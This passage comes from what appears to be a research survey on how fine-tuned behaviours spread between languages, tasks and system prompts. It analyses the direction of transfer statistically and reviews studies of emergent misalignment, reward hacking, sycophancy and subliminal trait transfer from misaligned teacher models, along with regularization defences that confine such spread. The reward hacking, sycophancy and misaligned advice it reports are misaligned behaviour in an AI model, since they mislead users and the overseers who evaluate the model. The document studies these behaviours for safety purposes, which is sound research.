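Nadaf measured the spread of misalignment between financial and medical advice without using a threshold. He took pairs of ready-made answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and subtracted the aligned answer's log-probability under the model from the misaligned answer's. Training on risky financial advice raised this difference by 51 nats (natural-log units) on medical questions, while training on bad medical advice raised it by 11 nats on financial questions.

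This apparently large asymmetry comes from one pair of topics in one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The logarithm for a whole answer adds up contributions from every word, so longer test answers can produce larger changes. Nadaf matched the lengths of the misaligned and aligned answers to each question, but medical and financial answers may still differ in length. Measuring the change per word, or dividing it by the change in each source's own topic, might give a much smaller gap.

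Harmless training also raises one part of this measure, the log-probability of the misaligned answers. In a separate experiment, training on a mixture of bad data from four topics raised it by 128.2 nats, while a harmless mixture of the same size and variety raised it by 115.2, so most of the increase did not come from learning bad behavior. A fair test of finance and medicine would therefore subtract the effect of training on good financial advice from the finance-to-medicine result, and the effect of training on good medical advice from the medicine-to-finance result.

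### Fitting the target

A correction that uses data from the target can also make it look as if a behavior has transferred. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in a different setting in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They asked models to answer questions as particular kinds of people, changed one attribute of the person at a time, and recorded how the answers shifted. They then compared each model before and after its later training, which had strengthened the effect of some attributes more than others.

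The researchers tested whether this pattern of changes, learned from one model, could predict the changes in another. They adjusted the pattern to the new model's overall responsiveness. For comparison, they ignored the pattern and multiplied all the new model's original effects by a single number fitted to that model. The first model's pattern predicted worse than the single number in 40 of 42 cases. A more flexible adjustment removed the clear losses but brought no clear benefit. The apparent success of predictions from another model's pattern could come from fitting them to the new model.

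"Transfer" in this work means reusing a fitted pattern, and no behavior spread through fine-tuning. The lesson still applies to a transfer matrix whose columns have each been rescaled to fit the target, because the rescaling may be what makes the matrix look symmetric. Zhou and colleagues guard against this by testing whether a detailed pattern predicts results on new questions better than one overall multiplier does. Making all of a model's responses uniformly stronger or weaker can't improve the score on that test.

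### What rescaling cannot explain

Siboni and Rostami found a few pairs of tasks where training on A helps B but training on B hurts A. Multiplying or dividing these effects by positive numbers can't remove the asymmetry, because it doesn't change their signs. More training can't remove it either if it only magnifies the existing effects.

Other differences in training and measurement can change the sign of an effect. The Adam optimizer does so in the two-parameter example, and a scoring threshold can too. Siboni and Rostami counted a written answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer exceeded 0.85. When they used their equations to choose better mixtures, accuracy fell slightly in two of eight tests, although neither fall was clearly different from zero. Without the threshold, all eight effects were positive. Opposite signs are therefore strong evidence against unequal doses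 and careless division, but weaker evidence against a problem with the test.

This reply is rarely available for habits and misalignment, because their rates usually start near zero and can hardly fall. For these behaviors, the question is whether the gap is too large for the dose to explain. It probably is for the goblin habit that Zhao and colleagues taught to small models. The habit spread from the default prompt at a rate of 40.2%, which is at least 0.40 of the source rate, since no rate can exceed 100%. In the other direction, it spread at a rate of probably less than 10% from a source rate of 63.8%, a ratio of at most 0.16. The two ratios therefore still differ by a factor of at least two and a half.

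## Can one number per context account for the direction?

If some contexts are better sources than others, or easier targets, then one number for each context should predict which way a behavior spreads more between any two of them. Grouping the terms of D by context, rather than by breadth and receptivity, gives

D(A,B) = h(A) − h(B) + [p(A,B) − p(B,A)], where h(A) = b(A) − r(A).

The net score h is a context's breadth minus its receptivity. A context can spread behavior widely and still have a net score of zero if behavior spreads into it just as readily. The last bracket holds the pair-specific effects, and affinities that are equal in both directions cancel there.

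A context may have a high net score h because it is a broad source or because it is an unreceptive target. D is the same in either case, so telling the two apart requires the rows and columns of T.

Psychologists use the same breakdown for groups in which every member rates or talks to every other. Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, describes the social relations model, which has an actor effect (one person may like everybody), a partner effect (one person may be liked by everybody) and a relationship effect (one person may like another more than either tendency predicts). Warner (1980) explains in *Round robin analysis of variance* that such data need a modified analysis of variance because some cells of the table are empty, as they are in a transfer matrix without its diagonal. *Multilevel modelling of double-sampled clustered social networks with individual-level data* (2026) adds separate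 effects for people and for their households, and the same extension could separate the effects of languages from those of language families.

### Three contexts at a time

If net scores explain every direction, then D(A,B) = h(A) − h(B) for all pairs. Going around any three contexts, each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so

D(A,B) + D(B,C) + D(C,A) = 0.

Heights work the same way. If A is 6 meters above B and B is 4 meters above C, A must be 10 meters above C.

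Take three invented contexts with D(P,Q) = 6, D(Q,R) = 4 and D(P,R) = 2. Scores would require D(P,R) to be 10, so the triple sum is 6 + 4 − 2 = 8 instead of zero. The scores that leave the smallest squared errors are

h(A) = (1/n) Σ D(A,·),

where the sum runs over the other contexts and n counts all of them, including A. In the example they are 2.67 for P, −0.67 for Q and −2 for R.

| Pair | Measured D | D predicted by the scores | Left over |
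|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 6 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| Q, R | 4 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| P, R | 2 | 4.67 | −2.67 |

The squared measured values sum to 56 and the squared leftovers to 21.3, so the scores account for 62% of the squared asymmetry.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed this method for turning pairwise comparisons into an overall ranking. They call the triple sum the "curl" and treat the size of the leftover as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They also show that when every pair has been compared and every triple sum is zero, some set of scores reproduces all the comparisons exactly. This is not guaranteed when some pairs are missing. In one of their examples, every triangle is consistent, but a loop through six items is not. A study that measures only some pairs in both directions therefore has to check longer loops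 too.

A share of 62% sounds respectable, but random numbers would do slightly better. With n contexts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n − 1 free scores, because adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. If the asymmetries were independent random numbers of similar size, the scores would on average account for

(n − 1) / [n(n − 1)/2] = 2/n

of the squared asymmetry. That is 67% for three contexts, 50% for four and 25% for eight, so small grids are weak evidence for scores.

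The triple sum also has an advantage over the share, because errors that shift a whole row or column equally don't change it. Suppose a researcher underestimates the starting rate in one target by 5 points, so that every entry in its column is 5 points too high. The target then looks more receptive, and its net score falls by 5 points relative to the others. But in any triple that includes this target, one term rises by 5 and another falls by 5, so the triple sum stays the same. A constant added to a row also changes the net scores but not the triple sums.

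### Scores that multiply

Breadth and receptivity might multiply instead of adding. Suppose T(A,B) = b(A) · r(B), and three contexts have breadths of 4, 2 and 1 and receptivities of 1, 2 and 4. The asymmetries are then 6 between the first and second, 6 between the second and third, and 15 between the first and third. The triple sum is 6 + 6 − 15 = −3, even though the scores account for every entry exactly.

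Taking logarithms fixes this, as long as every entry is positive. If T(A,B) = s(A,B) · b(A) · r(B), where s is the same in both directions, then

log T(A,B) − log T(B,A) = log[b(A)/r(A)] − log[b(B)/r(B)].

Each context again has one number, and the triple sum of these logarithmic differences is zero. Without logarithms, the test is

T(A,B) · T(B,C) · T(C,A) = T(A,C) · T(C,B) · T(B,A).

In the example, both sides equal 64. Jiang and colleagues point out that the same rule applies to exchange rates. Goods can have consistent prices only if trading one for a second, the second for a third, and the third back for the first brings no profit.

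Statisticians call a table with this structure quasi-symmetric. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) credits the idea to Caussinus in 1965 and mentions its use in the gravity model of migration, where the number of people who move from one place to another depends on how strongly the first sends people out, how strongly the second draws them in, and a link that is equal in both directions. *Quasi-symmetry and geometric marginal homogeneity* (2025) describes quasi-symmetry as weaker than full symmetry, because row and column totals may differ and only the interactions must be symmetric. The paper measures how far a table departs from quasi-symmetry by the size of the asymmetric part of those interactions.

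### Why the target's share of transfer isn't enough

Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that the target accounted for 75% of the variation in transfer when only the language changed. This doesn't imply that receptivity scores also explain most of the direction.

Part of the target's share is unrelated to direction. For example, the large average gain on TruthfulQA raises T(A,B) and T(B,A) equally for any two languages, so it cancels out in D.

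The rest depends on two correlations that the share doesn't reveal. In a large matrix, the share of the squared asymmetry that net scores explain is

Var(h) / [Var(h) + V · (1 − ρ)],

where V is the variance of the pair-specific effects and ρ is the correlation between the effects in the two directions of a pair. Var(h) in turn shrinks if good sources also tend to be receptive targets. Suppose the target accounts for 50% of the variation in T, the source for 10% and the pair for 40%.

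| Breadth and receptivity | Pair-specific effects in the two directions | Share of squared asymmetry explained by net scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Equal | 100% |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 60% |
| Unrelated | Opposite | 43% |
| Perfectly correlated | Opposite | 16% |

A target share of 50% is thus compatible with scores explaining nearly all of the direction or very little of it.

*Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (2019) reports estimates of both correlations from a study of who asks whom for advice. After adjusting for friendships and the organizational chart, the person asked accounted for 43% of the remaining variation and the person asking for 23%. The effects of the two roles correlated at 0.42. The pair-specific effects correlated at 0.64 between the two directions, so they were largely mutual. With these figures, the formula gives a share of about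 three quarters, even though the person asked accounted for less than half of the variation in asking.

### Languages and benchmarks

The share for fine-tuning has to be calculated from the matrices. Neither Dymkiewicz and colleagues nor Siboni and Rostami apply the triple test, but their appendix tables contain all the data required for it. The results below are new calculations from those tables and from the misalignment rates that Askin and colleagues published for student models.

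| Matrix | Contexts | Share explained by net scores | Average share for random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 11 | 87% | 18% |
| Languages without Spanish | 10 | 80% | 20% |
| Languages without Spanish and Italian | 9 | 71% | 22% |
| Benchmarks | 4 | 95% | 50% |
| Benchmarks without Global-MMLU | 3 | 42% | 67% |
| Misalignment in student models | 4 | 96% | 50% |
| Tasks made from one set of papers | 8 | 20% | 25% |

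Scores work best for languages. Net scores correctly predict the stronger direction in 47 of the 55 pairs, and the largest asymmetry among the eight misses is only 0.26 points, between French and Bengali. The result doesn't depend on adding rather than multiplying, since the share is 85% with logarithms. It also doesn't depend only on Spanish, which has by far the lowest net score (−0.86), or on Italian, which has the next lowest (−0.41).

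For languages, the net scores mostly reflect receptivity, whose variance is about four times that of breadth. French has the highest net score, at 0.38, followed by Bengali at 0.34. Bengali is the weakest donor of the eleven, but training on other languages raises its scores so little that it still helps them more than they help it. English, the strongest donor, ranks fourth.

The languages' net scores leave some pair-specific asymmetry unexplained, especially among the Romance languages. French helped Italian by 1.34 points more than Italian helped French, while their net scores predict a gap of 0.79. Portuguese helped Spanish by 1.49 points more than Spanish helped Portuguese, while the predicted gap is 1.13. Similarity between these languages could explain the excess only if it multiplies the scores instead of adding to transfer.

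The 87% describes gains averaged over benchmarks, and TruthfulQA alone produced nearly four fifths of the mean gain between languages. Spanish has the highest mean gain as a target, at 2.13 points, but its median gain is 0.71 points, below Chinese (0.92) and Italian (0.75). Its extreme net score therefore reflects some very large gains, and a matrix for Global-MMLU alone might rank the languages differently. The published matrix has no error intervals, so it's hard to say how much of the remaining 13% is noise.

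The 95% for benchmarks is much less impressive. Global-MMLU gained 2.46 to 2.95 points more from each of the other three benchmarks than that benchmark gained from Global-MMLU, and these three asymmetries make up 92% of the squared total. When one context differs from all the others by about the same amount, a single low score for that context will always fit well. The fit would be just as good if the asymmetries arose because the starting accuracies on Global-MMLU were a few points too low. A random error that large is unlikely, because the figures are averages over nine models and eleven languages, but the triple test can't rule out a systematic error.

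Without Global-MMLU, the scores explain less of the asymmetry than they would if the data were random numbers. The other three benchmarks form a cycle, so no ranking of them fits all the results. ARC-Challenge helped TruthfulQA more than the reverse by 0.42 points, TruthfulQA helped HellaSwag more than the reverse by 1.39, and HellaSwag helped ARC-Challenge more than the reverse by 0.12. But the 0.42 and 0.12 gaps are small enough that a slightly different set of test questions could reverse them.

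### Misaligned students

Of the misalignment figures here, only those for Askin and colleagues' student models cover both directions of several pairs of contexts. The four contexts fall in a consistent order, but the sizes of the gaps are stronger evidence for one score per context, because the gaps also nearly add up. With four contexts, random numbers would reach a share of 96% only about once in seventy tries.

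These are final rates rather than increases, but subtracting a target's starting rate would only shift its whole column and leave the triple sums unchanged. The four triple sums range from 4.4 to 20.4 points in size. The largest is for finance tutoring, sports summaries and medical advice. The gaps from finance tutoring to summaries (31.5 points) and from summaries to medical advice (17.7 points) imply a gap of 49.2 points between finance tutoring and medical advice, but the measured gap is 28.8.

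A high share could also come from unequal training and measurement. A context whose teacher passed on more misalignment everywhere would look like a broad source, and a context whose test left more room for bad answers would look like a receptive target. The 96% share means one number per context is nearly enough to describe these asymmetries, whether that number reflects the context itself or how the researchers trained and tested in it.

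### Eight tasks with large pair effects

Siboni and Rostami's tasks give the opposite result. Net scores account for 20% of the squared asymmetry between their eight task types on Qwen3-32B, slightly less than the 25% expected from random numbers. The scores predict the stronger direction in 17 of 28 pairs, compared with 14 expected by chance.

The published intervals imply that random error contributes only about 13 of the 230.6 squared points of total asymmetry, or 6%. If errors in different pairs are roughly independent, they would produce triple sums of about 1.2 points, but the typical (root-mean-square) triple sum is 5.1 points.

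The four tasks with written answers show how scores can fail even when a ranking exists. Each entry is the number of points by which the row's task helped the column's task, minus the number by which the column's task helped the row's.

| | Multi-hop questions | Causal explanations | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Definitions** | 6.51 | 4.73 | 1.64 |
| **Multi-hop questions** | – | 8.16 | 5.88 |
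| **Causal explanations** | – | – | 5.48 |

Every entry is positive, so the order from definitions to critiques is consistent. But the three steps along that order (6.51, 8.16 and 5.48) add up to 20.15 points, while the measured gap between the two ends is 1.64. Changing the scale of the scores can't fix this, because any rule by which a larger difference in scores produces a larger asymmetry would make the gap between the ends the largest in the table, and it is the smallest. Its interval runs from 0.55 to 2.66 points, below the intervals of all three steps.

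Other triples have no consistent ranking. Definitions helped causal explanations 4.73 points more than the reverse. Causal explanations helped multiple-choice questions with several correct answers 3.43 points more than the reverse, and those questions helped definitions 0.87 points more than the reverse. The intervals for all three gaps exclude zero, and the triple sum is 9.03 points.

These figures are relative to an average source, which removes differences in receptivity from the net scores, so the 20% could be too low. Siboni and Rostami report average source effects for the four written tasks, ranging from +2.40 points for causal explanations to −0.68 for definitions. Adding these averages back raises the share among the four tasks from 56% to 70%, where random numbers would give 50%. The experiment can't separate these averages from the effect of having more sources in the mixture,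 so the 70% is only a rough guide. But adding the averages shifts whole columns, so it doesn't change any triple sum, including the one of 9.03 points, although the three gaps in that sum might no longer all have the same sign.

Net scores fail, and a richer rule that multiplies one general quality for each source by a positive sensitivity for each target cannot explain the results either. Such a rule fits the fact that the written tasks react much more strongly than the others, and it would produce nonzero triple sums without any effects specific to particular pairs. But it also requires a source that is well above average for one target to be above average for the rest, and multi-hop questions were the best source for causal explanations and the worst for critiques.

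## Do contexts keep their roles across models, data and behaviors?

A developer who has measured how far behavior spreads between contexts can reuse the results for the next model or behavior only if the contexts keep their roles. Siboni and Rostami conclude that transfer is "a property of the data", while Dymkiewicz and colleagues call the exact order of receptive targets "model-specific".

### The same tasks in other models

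Siboni and Rostami measured the effects of their task types on several models and on a second set of texts. They compared the results for three targets: causal explanations, multi-hop questions and critiques. The table shows how closely each set of effects correlates with the effects for Qwen3-32B on the neuroscience papers.

| Model and texts | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, same papers | 0.88 |
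| Qwen3-0.6B, same papers | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, same papers | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, same papers | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B, same papers | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-32B, cancer abstracts | 0.55 |

The largest effects were the most consistent across models. In all six models trained on the neuroscience papers, replacing an average source with critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by at least 9 points. Of the 21 effects on the three targets, 11 had the same sign in all six models, whereas fewer than one would be expected to if the signs were random.

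Siboni and Rostami also used the 32B results to choose a mixture of training sources for each target, then trained the four smaller models on these mixtures. The chosen mixtures beat an equal mixture of all seven sources in 11 of 12 tests and scored 4.44 points higher on average across all 12. Choosing from each model's own measurements raised the average gain to 6.53 points, so about a third of that gain depended on the particular model.

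The largest asymmetry was also between the same two tasks each time. Multi-hop questions helped causal explanations more than causal explanations helped multi-hop questions, by 8.16 points on Qwen3-32B, 7.09 on Mistral and 4.81 with the cancer abstracts. Yet one score per context explained almost none of the asymmetry between these eight tasks. Pair-specific effects can therefore persist across models even when per-context scores explain little. Recording these effects takes more values than recording one score per context, since eight tasks have 56 ordered pairs.

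Agreement between models doesn't prove that the effects come from the tasks themselves. All six models learned from the same generated examples, and the same similarity rule scored their written answers. A quirk in either could produce the same pattern in every model.

The cancer abstracts don't settle this, because the second experiment also had shorter documents, smaller training pools and about a tenth as many test questions. Having fewer questions lowers the correlation even if the true effects are the same:

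observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂),

where reliability is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that isn't noise. If the reliabilities were 0.9 for the papers and 0.5 for the abstracts, an observed correlation of 0.55 would mean a true one of about 0.8. But the abstracts' correlation with Mistral was only 0.28, which would rise to about 0.4. It therefore remains unclear how much the choice of texts matters.

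### Nine rankings of languages

Dymkiewicz and colleagues asked whether their nine models agreed on which targets gain most from a given source. For each source, they ranked the targets within each model and compared the rankings of every two models using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of targets in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and random rankings average 0. The median was 0.03 when only the language changed and 0.11 when only the benchmark changed. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.03 means that two models agree on which of two languages gains more 51.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

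Dymkiewicz and colleagues nevertheless describe broad tiers as stable, with Romance languages gaining more than Hindi and Bengali in all the models. This is hard to reconcile with such a low tau. Training on English leaves ten target languages, which form 45 pairs. Eight of those pairs compare a Romance language with Hindi or Bengali. If the models agreed on those eight and ordered the rest at random, tau would average 8/45, or about 0.18. The tiers probably describe the average over models better than they describe each model.

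Much of the disagreement could be noise. If training changed whether 20 of the 400 answers in a test were correct, and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net result would typically vary by about √20 ≈ 4.5 questions, or 1.1 points. The average gains of all the languages except Spanish lie within about 1.1 points of one another, so their order could easily differ from model to model even if their true receptivities were the same.

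"A property of the data" and "model-specific" can therefore both be fair descriptions. Siboni and Rostami used about 2,000 test questions for each written task and found some effects of around 10 points. Their correlations also give the most weight to those large effects, whereas tau counts a near tie as much as a wide gap. Their results fit both descriptions, since the largest effects persisted but 10 of the 21 changed sign in at least one model.

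Some differences between models are harder to attribute to noise. Training on TruthfulQA greatly improved performance on the other benchmarks for Gemma 3 4B, but for the Qwen models its effect was modest and occasionally negative. These comparisons average over eleven source languages. Global-MMLU remained a poor source in all three model families, with effects on other benchmarks close to zero.

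Donor scores on Global-MMLU correlate modestly (0.46) with those on the machine-translated benchmarks, which suggests that a language's role as a source also depends on the benchmark. The benchmarks differ in both subject and translation, so either difference could be responsible.

### From one behavior to another

A context's role might also depend on the behavior. Zhao and colleagues trained models under the default prompt or one of three other prompts. The table shows how often, in percent, each behavior appeared on average under prompts other than those three. The averages for models trained under the default prompt may include results under that same prompt, which would raise them slightly.

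| Behavior | Trained under the default prompt | Trained under one of the three other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Goblin mentions | 46.4 | 0.4 |
| Sycophancy | 52.3 | 46.1 |
| Reward hacking | 64.5 | 27.0 |

The default prompt was the broader source for all three behaviors, but its lead ranged from 6 points for sycophancy to 46 for goblins. These are final rates, so the high sycophancy figures may partly reflect the model's existing tendency to agree with users.

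Two individual prompts also kept their order across behaviors. On Qwen3-4B, "You are a helpful assistant" was a broader source than the playful mentor prompt for both behaviors, with a narrowness of 16.6 versus 61.9 points for goblins and −0.5 versus 18.5 for reward hacking, although the test prompts differed somewhat. On Llama, the helpful assistant prompt's narrowness was similarly low, at 9.6 and 0.8 points. A ranking of prompts may therefore carry over to a new behavior even when the amount of spread does not. Zhao and colleagues caution that the link between persona distance and narrowness varies in strength between behaviors.

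For misalignment, the ranking of source tasks held across models and training methods. The table gives average misalignment rates in percent from two experiments by Askin and colleagues.

| Source task | Llama, trained on bad answers | Qwen students of misaligned teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Advice | 59.6 | 45.3 |
| Critique | 56.7 | 36.0 |
| Summarization | 22.7 | 20.5 |

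Two random rankings of four tasks have a 1 in 24 chance of matching. But both experiments started from the same sets of bad answers, and the bad summaries were milder than the rest, which could keep summarization in last place regardless of the model.

The teacher affected the students' misalignment more than the text they learned from. A student can learn to match a teacher's word probabilities on answers that another model wrote. When Askin and colleagues kept the medical tutoring teacher but used answers from the model misaligned in sports summaries, the student's misalignment rates in four test contexts changed by less than 4 points. Replacing the teacher changed these rates far more.

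The source task mattered a great deal for spreading misalignment but very little for removing it. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models, each on good answers from a single topic and task. In most cases, misalignment on a broad set of prompts fell almost to zero, regardless of which task had caused it or was used to remove it. One reason may be that the models had received extensive safety training earlier, so a few good examples could restore that behavior. Differences between tasks are also harder to see when most results are close to zero.

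### LoRA and animal preferences

Most of these experiments used LoRA, so a context's role might partly depend on the training method. In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' comparison, score changes from LoRA and full fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.83, but their signs matched in only about 67% of cases. If the changes followed a joint normal distribution centered on zero, that correlation would give matching signs in about 81% of cases. The difference suggests that a few large effects produce much of the correlation.

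LoRA also has a rank setting, which limits how complex a change the added weights can make. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used rank 32 for their main grid. Score changes at that rank correlated at 0.91 with those at rank 64 but only 0.71 with those at rank 128. The share of harmful results rose from 7.7% at rank 32 to 18.8% at rank 128.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that rank matters much more for subliminal learning. They told a Qwen model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 10,000 of these sequences and asked it for its favorite animal. When the sequences came from a model told it loved cats, the copy named cats in 39.0% of its answers at rank 8 but only 1.4% at rank 128. For eagles, the rates were 22.8% at rank 8 and 71.9% at rank 128. The effect disappeared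 with full fine-tuning, and Llama showed almost none of it at any rank.

That last result doesn't rule out subliminal learning in Llama. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama students on filtered answers from misaligned teachers, and on average 57.6% of the students' answers were misaligned, compared with 6.7% for the original model. These students learned a different trait, and they learned it from answers to ordinary requests rather than from number sequences.

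Nief and colleagues also varied the system prompt. The table shows the percentage of the time that the model named a wolf, at rank 8. In the Qwen and ChatGPT prompts, they told the model that it was Qwen or ChatGPT, respectively.

| Trained under ↓, tested under → | Qwen | Empty | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8 | 12.9 | 18.8 |
| Empty | 1.6 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| ChatGPT | 0.9 | 13.0 | 97.9 |

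The preference for wolves probably spread very little between the Qwen and ChatGPT prompts in either direction, and the model probably named wolves more often under the ChatGPT prompt to begin with. After training with the Qwen prompt, it named wolves 18.8% of the time under the ChatGPT prompt, compared with 0.9% in the reverse direction. But the rate under the ChatGPT prompt was almost the same after training with the empty prompt. Nief and colleagues report a single starting rate for wolves, 8.9%, so we can't subtract a separate starting rate for each prompt.

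In another comparison, they put the same Qwen text either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. These are the rates at rank 32, in percent.

| Animal | Trained in system prompt, tested in user message | Trained in user message, tested in system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 40.8 | 14.0 |
| Wolf | 30.6 | 9.5 |
| Owl | 51.8 | 45.4 |
| Eagle | 22.7 | 31.7 |

The stronger direction was different for eagles than for the other three animals. Unequal starting rates could again be responsible, but they can't explain why the gap for eagles changed with LoRA rank, because a starting rate is the same at every rank. The rate from system prompt to user message was 1.4 points higher than the reverse at rank 1, 10.4 points lower at rank 128 and 9.2 points higher at rank 512. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the results vary considerably with the number sequences in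 the training data.

### Truthfulness between languages

TruthfulQA produced most of the average gain between languages in Dymkiewicz and colleagues' grid, so the languages' net scores largely reflect how training on truthful answers in one language affects another. The direction of spread could easily differ for refusing harmful requests or agreeing with a user's mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues varied the system prompt, and Askin and colleagues varied the topic and task, so their results don't show whether a language or an agent setting would be a broad source of misalignment. Zhao and colleagues' results also don't show whether persona distance predicts spread when the context comes from earlier messages or a document, as it often does when a model works as an agent.

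## Does changing a context change how far behavior spreads from it?

Behavior trained under prompts close to the default persona tends to spread more widely, but closeness may not be the cause. Those prompts may also be shorter or less distinctive, and either feature could explain the spread. A stronger test is to change a context, or how a model responds to it, and see whether behavior from the same training then spreads differently.

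### Training first under the default prompt

Zhao and colleagues tested source breadth by fine-tuning models in two stages. They taught one behavior with no system prompt, then taught a behavior under one of three other prompts. They compared these models with models that had skipped the first stage.

When the model was trained to mention goblins before it was trained to be sycophantic, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Mentioning goblins is unrelated to accepting a user's wrong answer, so the first stage can't simply have taught the model part of the later behavior. But narrowness also falls if a behavior gets weaker under its own training prompt, and Zhao and colleagues give the separate rates only for cases where both stages taught the same behavior.

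In those cases narrowness fell further, from 63.5 to 4.8 points for goblins and from 51.0 to 5.8 for reward hacking. Part of that drop is expected, because the first stage had already spread the behavior to every prompt. But the second stage also raised goblin mentions under other prompts by 21.6 points, from 46.4% to 68.0%, whereas the same training without the first stage brought them to only 0.4%. Goblins therefore spread much more from the three prompts after the first stage, although a habit that already exists everywhere may also be easier to strengthen everywhere. For reward hacking, the second stage added too little to tell whether the same thing happened (2.6 points under the training prompt and 6.5 under the others).

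Goblin training under the default prompt also moved the other prompts' persona vectors closer to the default, as the persona account predicts. But the training must have changed many other things in the model, so the shorter distance could be a side effect.

### Teaching a prompt to answer like the default

To change the distance, Zhao and colleagues collected the model's default responses to 8,000 passages of web text and trained it to give the same responses under another prompt. They then taught it a behavior under that prompt. Narrowness fell in all nine conditions. For reward hacking, it fell from 18.5 to −0.1 points under the playful mentor prompt and from 34.6 to 2.0 points under a prompt describing a competitive person.

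They also trained the model to answer like other characters under the playful mentor prompt. The table gives the prompt's distance from the default after the first stage, and the narrowness, in points, of each behavior the model then learned under that prompt.

| First stage | Distance | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful mentor answers like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
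| Playful mentor answers like an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful mentor answers like an angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful mentor answers like a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| An unrelated prompt answers like an amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

All three behaviors were least narrow when answers under the prompt resembled the default's, which cut the distance between the prompt and the default by 94%. Reward hacking lost all its narrowness, but the narrowness of the goblin behavior fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. A behavior can therefore stay largely confined to a prompt even when that prompt is very close to the default by this measure.

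A smaller distance doesn't always mean broader spread, either. The playful mentor ended up farther from the default after imitating the competitor than after imitating the amnesiac or the angel, yet its goblin habit spread more widely. The gaps are only 4 to 5 points, so they could be noise.

The last row is a control because the unrelated training barely changed the playful mentor's distance. Sycophancy still became 9.1 points less narrow and reward hacking 7.5 points narrower, so some of the changes in the other rows probably come from extra fine-tuning of any kind. Relative to this control, training the mentor to answer like the default lowered narrowness by 11.1 points for goblins, 11.3 for sycophancy and 26.1 for reward hacking. Closeness therefore seems to increase breadth, but it can't be the only factor.

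The experiment provides less evidence about direction, because Zhao and colleagues measured only how far behavior spread from the playful mentor. A prompt that makes the model answer exactly as it would by default is hardly a separate context any more, so behavior should spread easily both ways between it and the default. Finding out whether D shrank would require also measuring spread from the default to the playful mentor, before and after the first stage.

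Another experiment changed what a model associated with a prompt without changing the prompt's wording. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Qwen2.5-7B first learned to answer in capitals when its system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on such an association reduced the later spread of the trait, but only if the model had already learned the association. Distinctive wording therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the wording was just as distinctive before the model learned the association.

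### Holding the default in place

If behavior reaches other contexts by way of the default persona, keeping the default unchanged should protect them all. Zhao and colleagues tried this with persona-preserving regularization, which adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + average over x of KL( f₀(· | default, x) ‖ f_θ(· | default, x) ).

L_task is the loss on the training examples under the training prompt, x is a user's request, f₀ is the original model, and f_θ is the model being trained. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they match. The KL term therefore penalizes the model for changing its answers when there is no system prompt, but not for changing them under the training prompt.

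They applied the penalty to behaviors taught under "You are a helpful assistant", which otherwise spread very widely. The figures are rates in percent, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Model and behavior | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, goblins | 56.0 → 61.0 | 39.4 → 4.5 |
| Qwen, reward hacking | 69.0 → 74.2 | 69.5 → 10.7 |
| Llama, goblins | 60.1 → 64.0 | 50.5 → 6.1 |
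| Llama, reward hacking | 87.9 → 86.7 | 87.1 → 24.5 |

The behavior stayed as strong as before in the context where the model learned it and mostly disappeared in other contexts. Mixing the original model's default answers into the training data worked about as well as the penalty.

This intervention acts on receptivity, because it makes behavior less likely to spread to the default prompt. The fall under that prompt was expected. But the goblin averages covered at least 17 prompts, so the default prompt alone could have lowered them by at most about six points. Most of the fall happened under other prompts, such as the noir detective and the merchant, where no penalty applied.

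The same method worked on the four system messages that accompanied risky financial advice in training. Misalignment under other prompts fell from 27.7–49.3% to 2.1–4.6%, while it stayed near 60% or higher under each training message. The session number had been one of the messages from which misalignment spread most, but with the penalty, misalignment spread slightly less from it than from the homunculus message. The earlier spread therefore depended on the training setup as much as on the message. A context evidently doesn't need to describe a character to confine a behavior, as long as training discourages the behavior from spreading.

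That raises doubt about whether the default persona is what matters. The penalty also provides counterexamples, since it shows the model requests it should answer as before. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with topics instead of persona prompts. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice made 51.7% of its medical answers and 19.8% of its general answers misaligned. Adding 5% more data, consisting of the original model's answers to ordinary requests, cut the general rate to 4.9% but left the medical rate nearly unchanged at 52.2%.

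The penalty's effect depends heavily on which data it is applied to. When Kaczér and colleagues penalized divergence from the original model on the bad medical advice itself, the general rate fell further, to 1.6%, but the medical rate also fell, to 35.8%. In their legal and security datasets, this penalty removed more than half of the misalignment in the training topic, while the added data left it intact. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern held in all four of their datasets.

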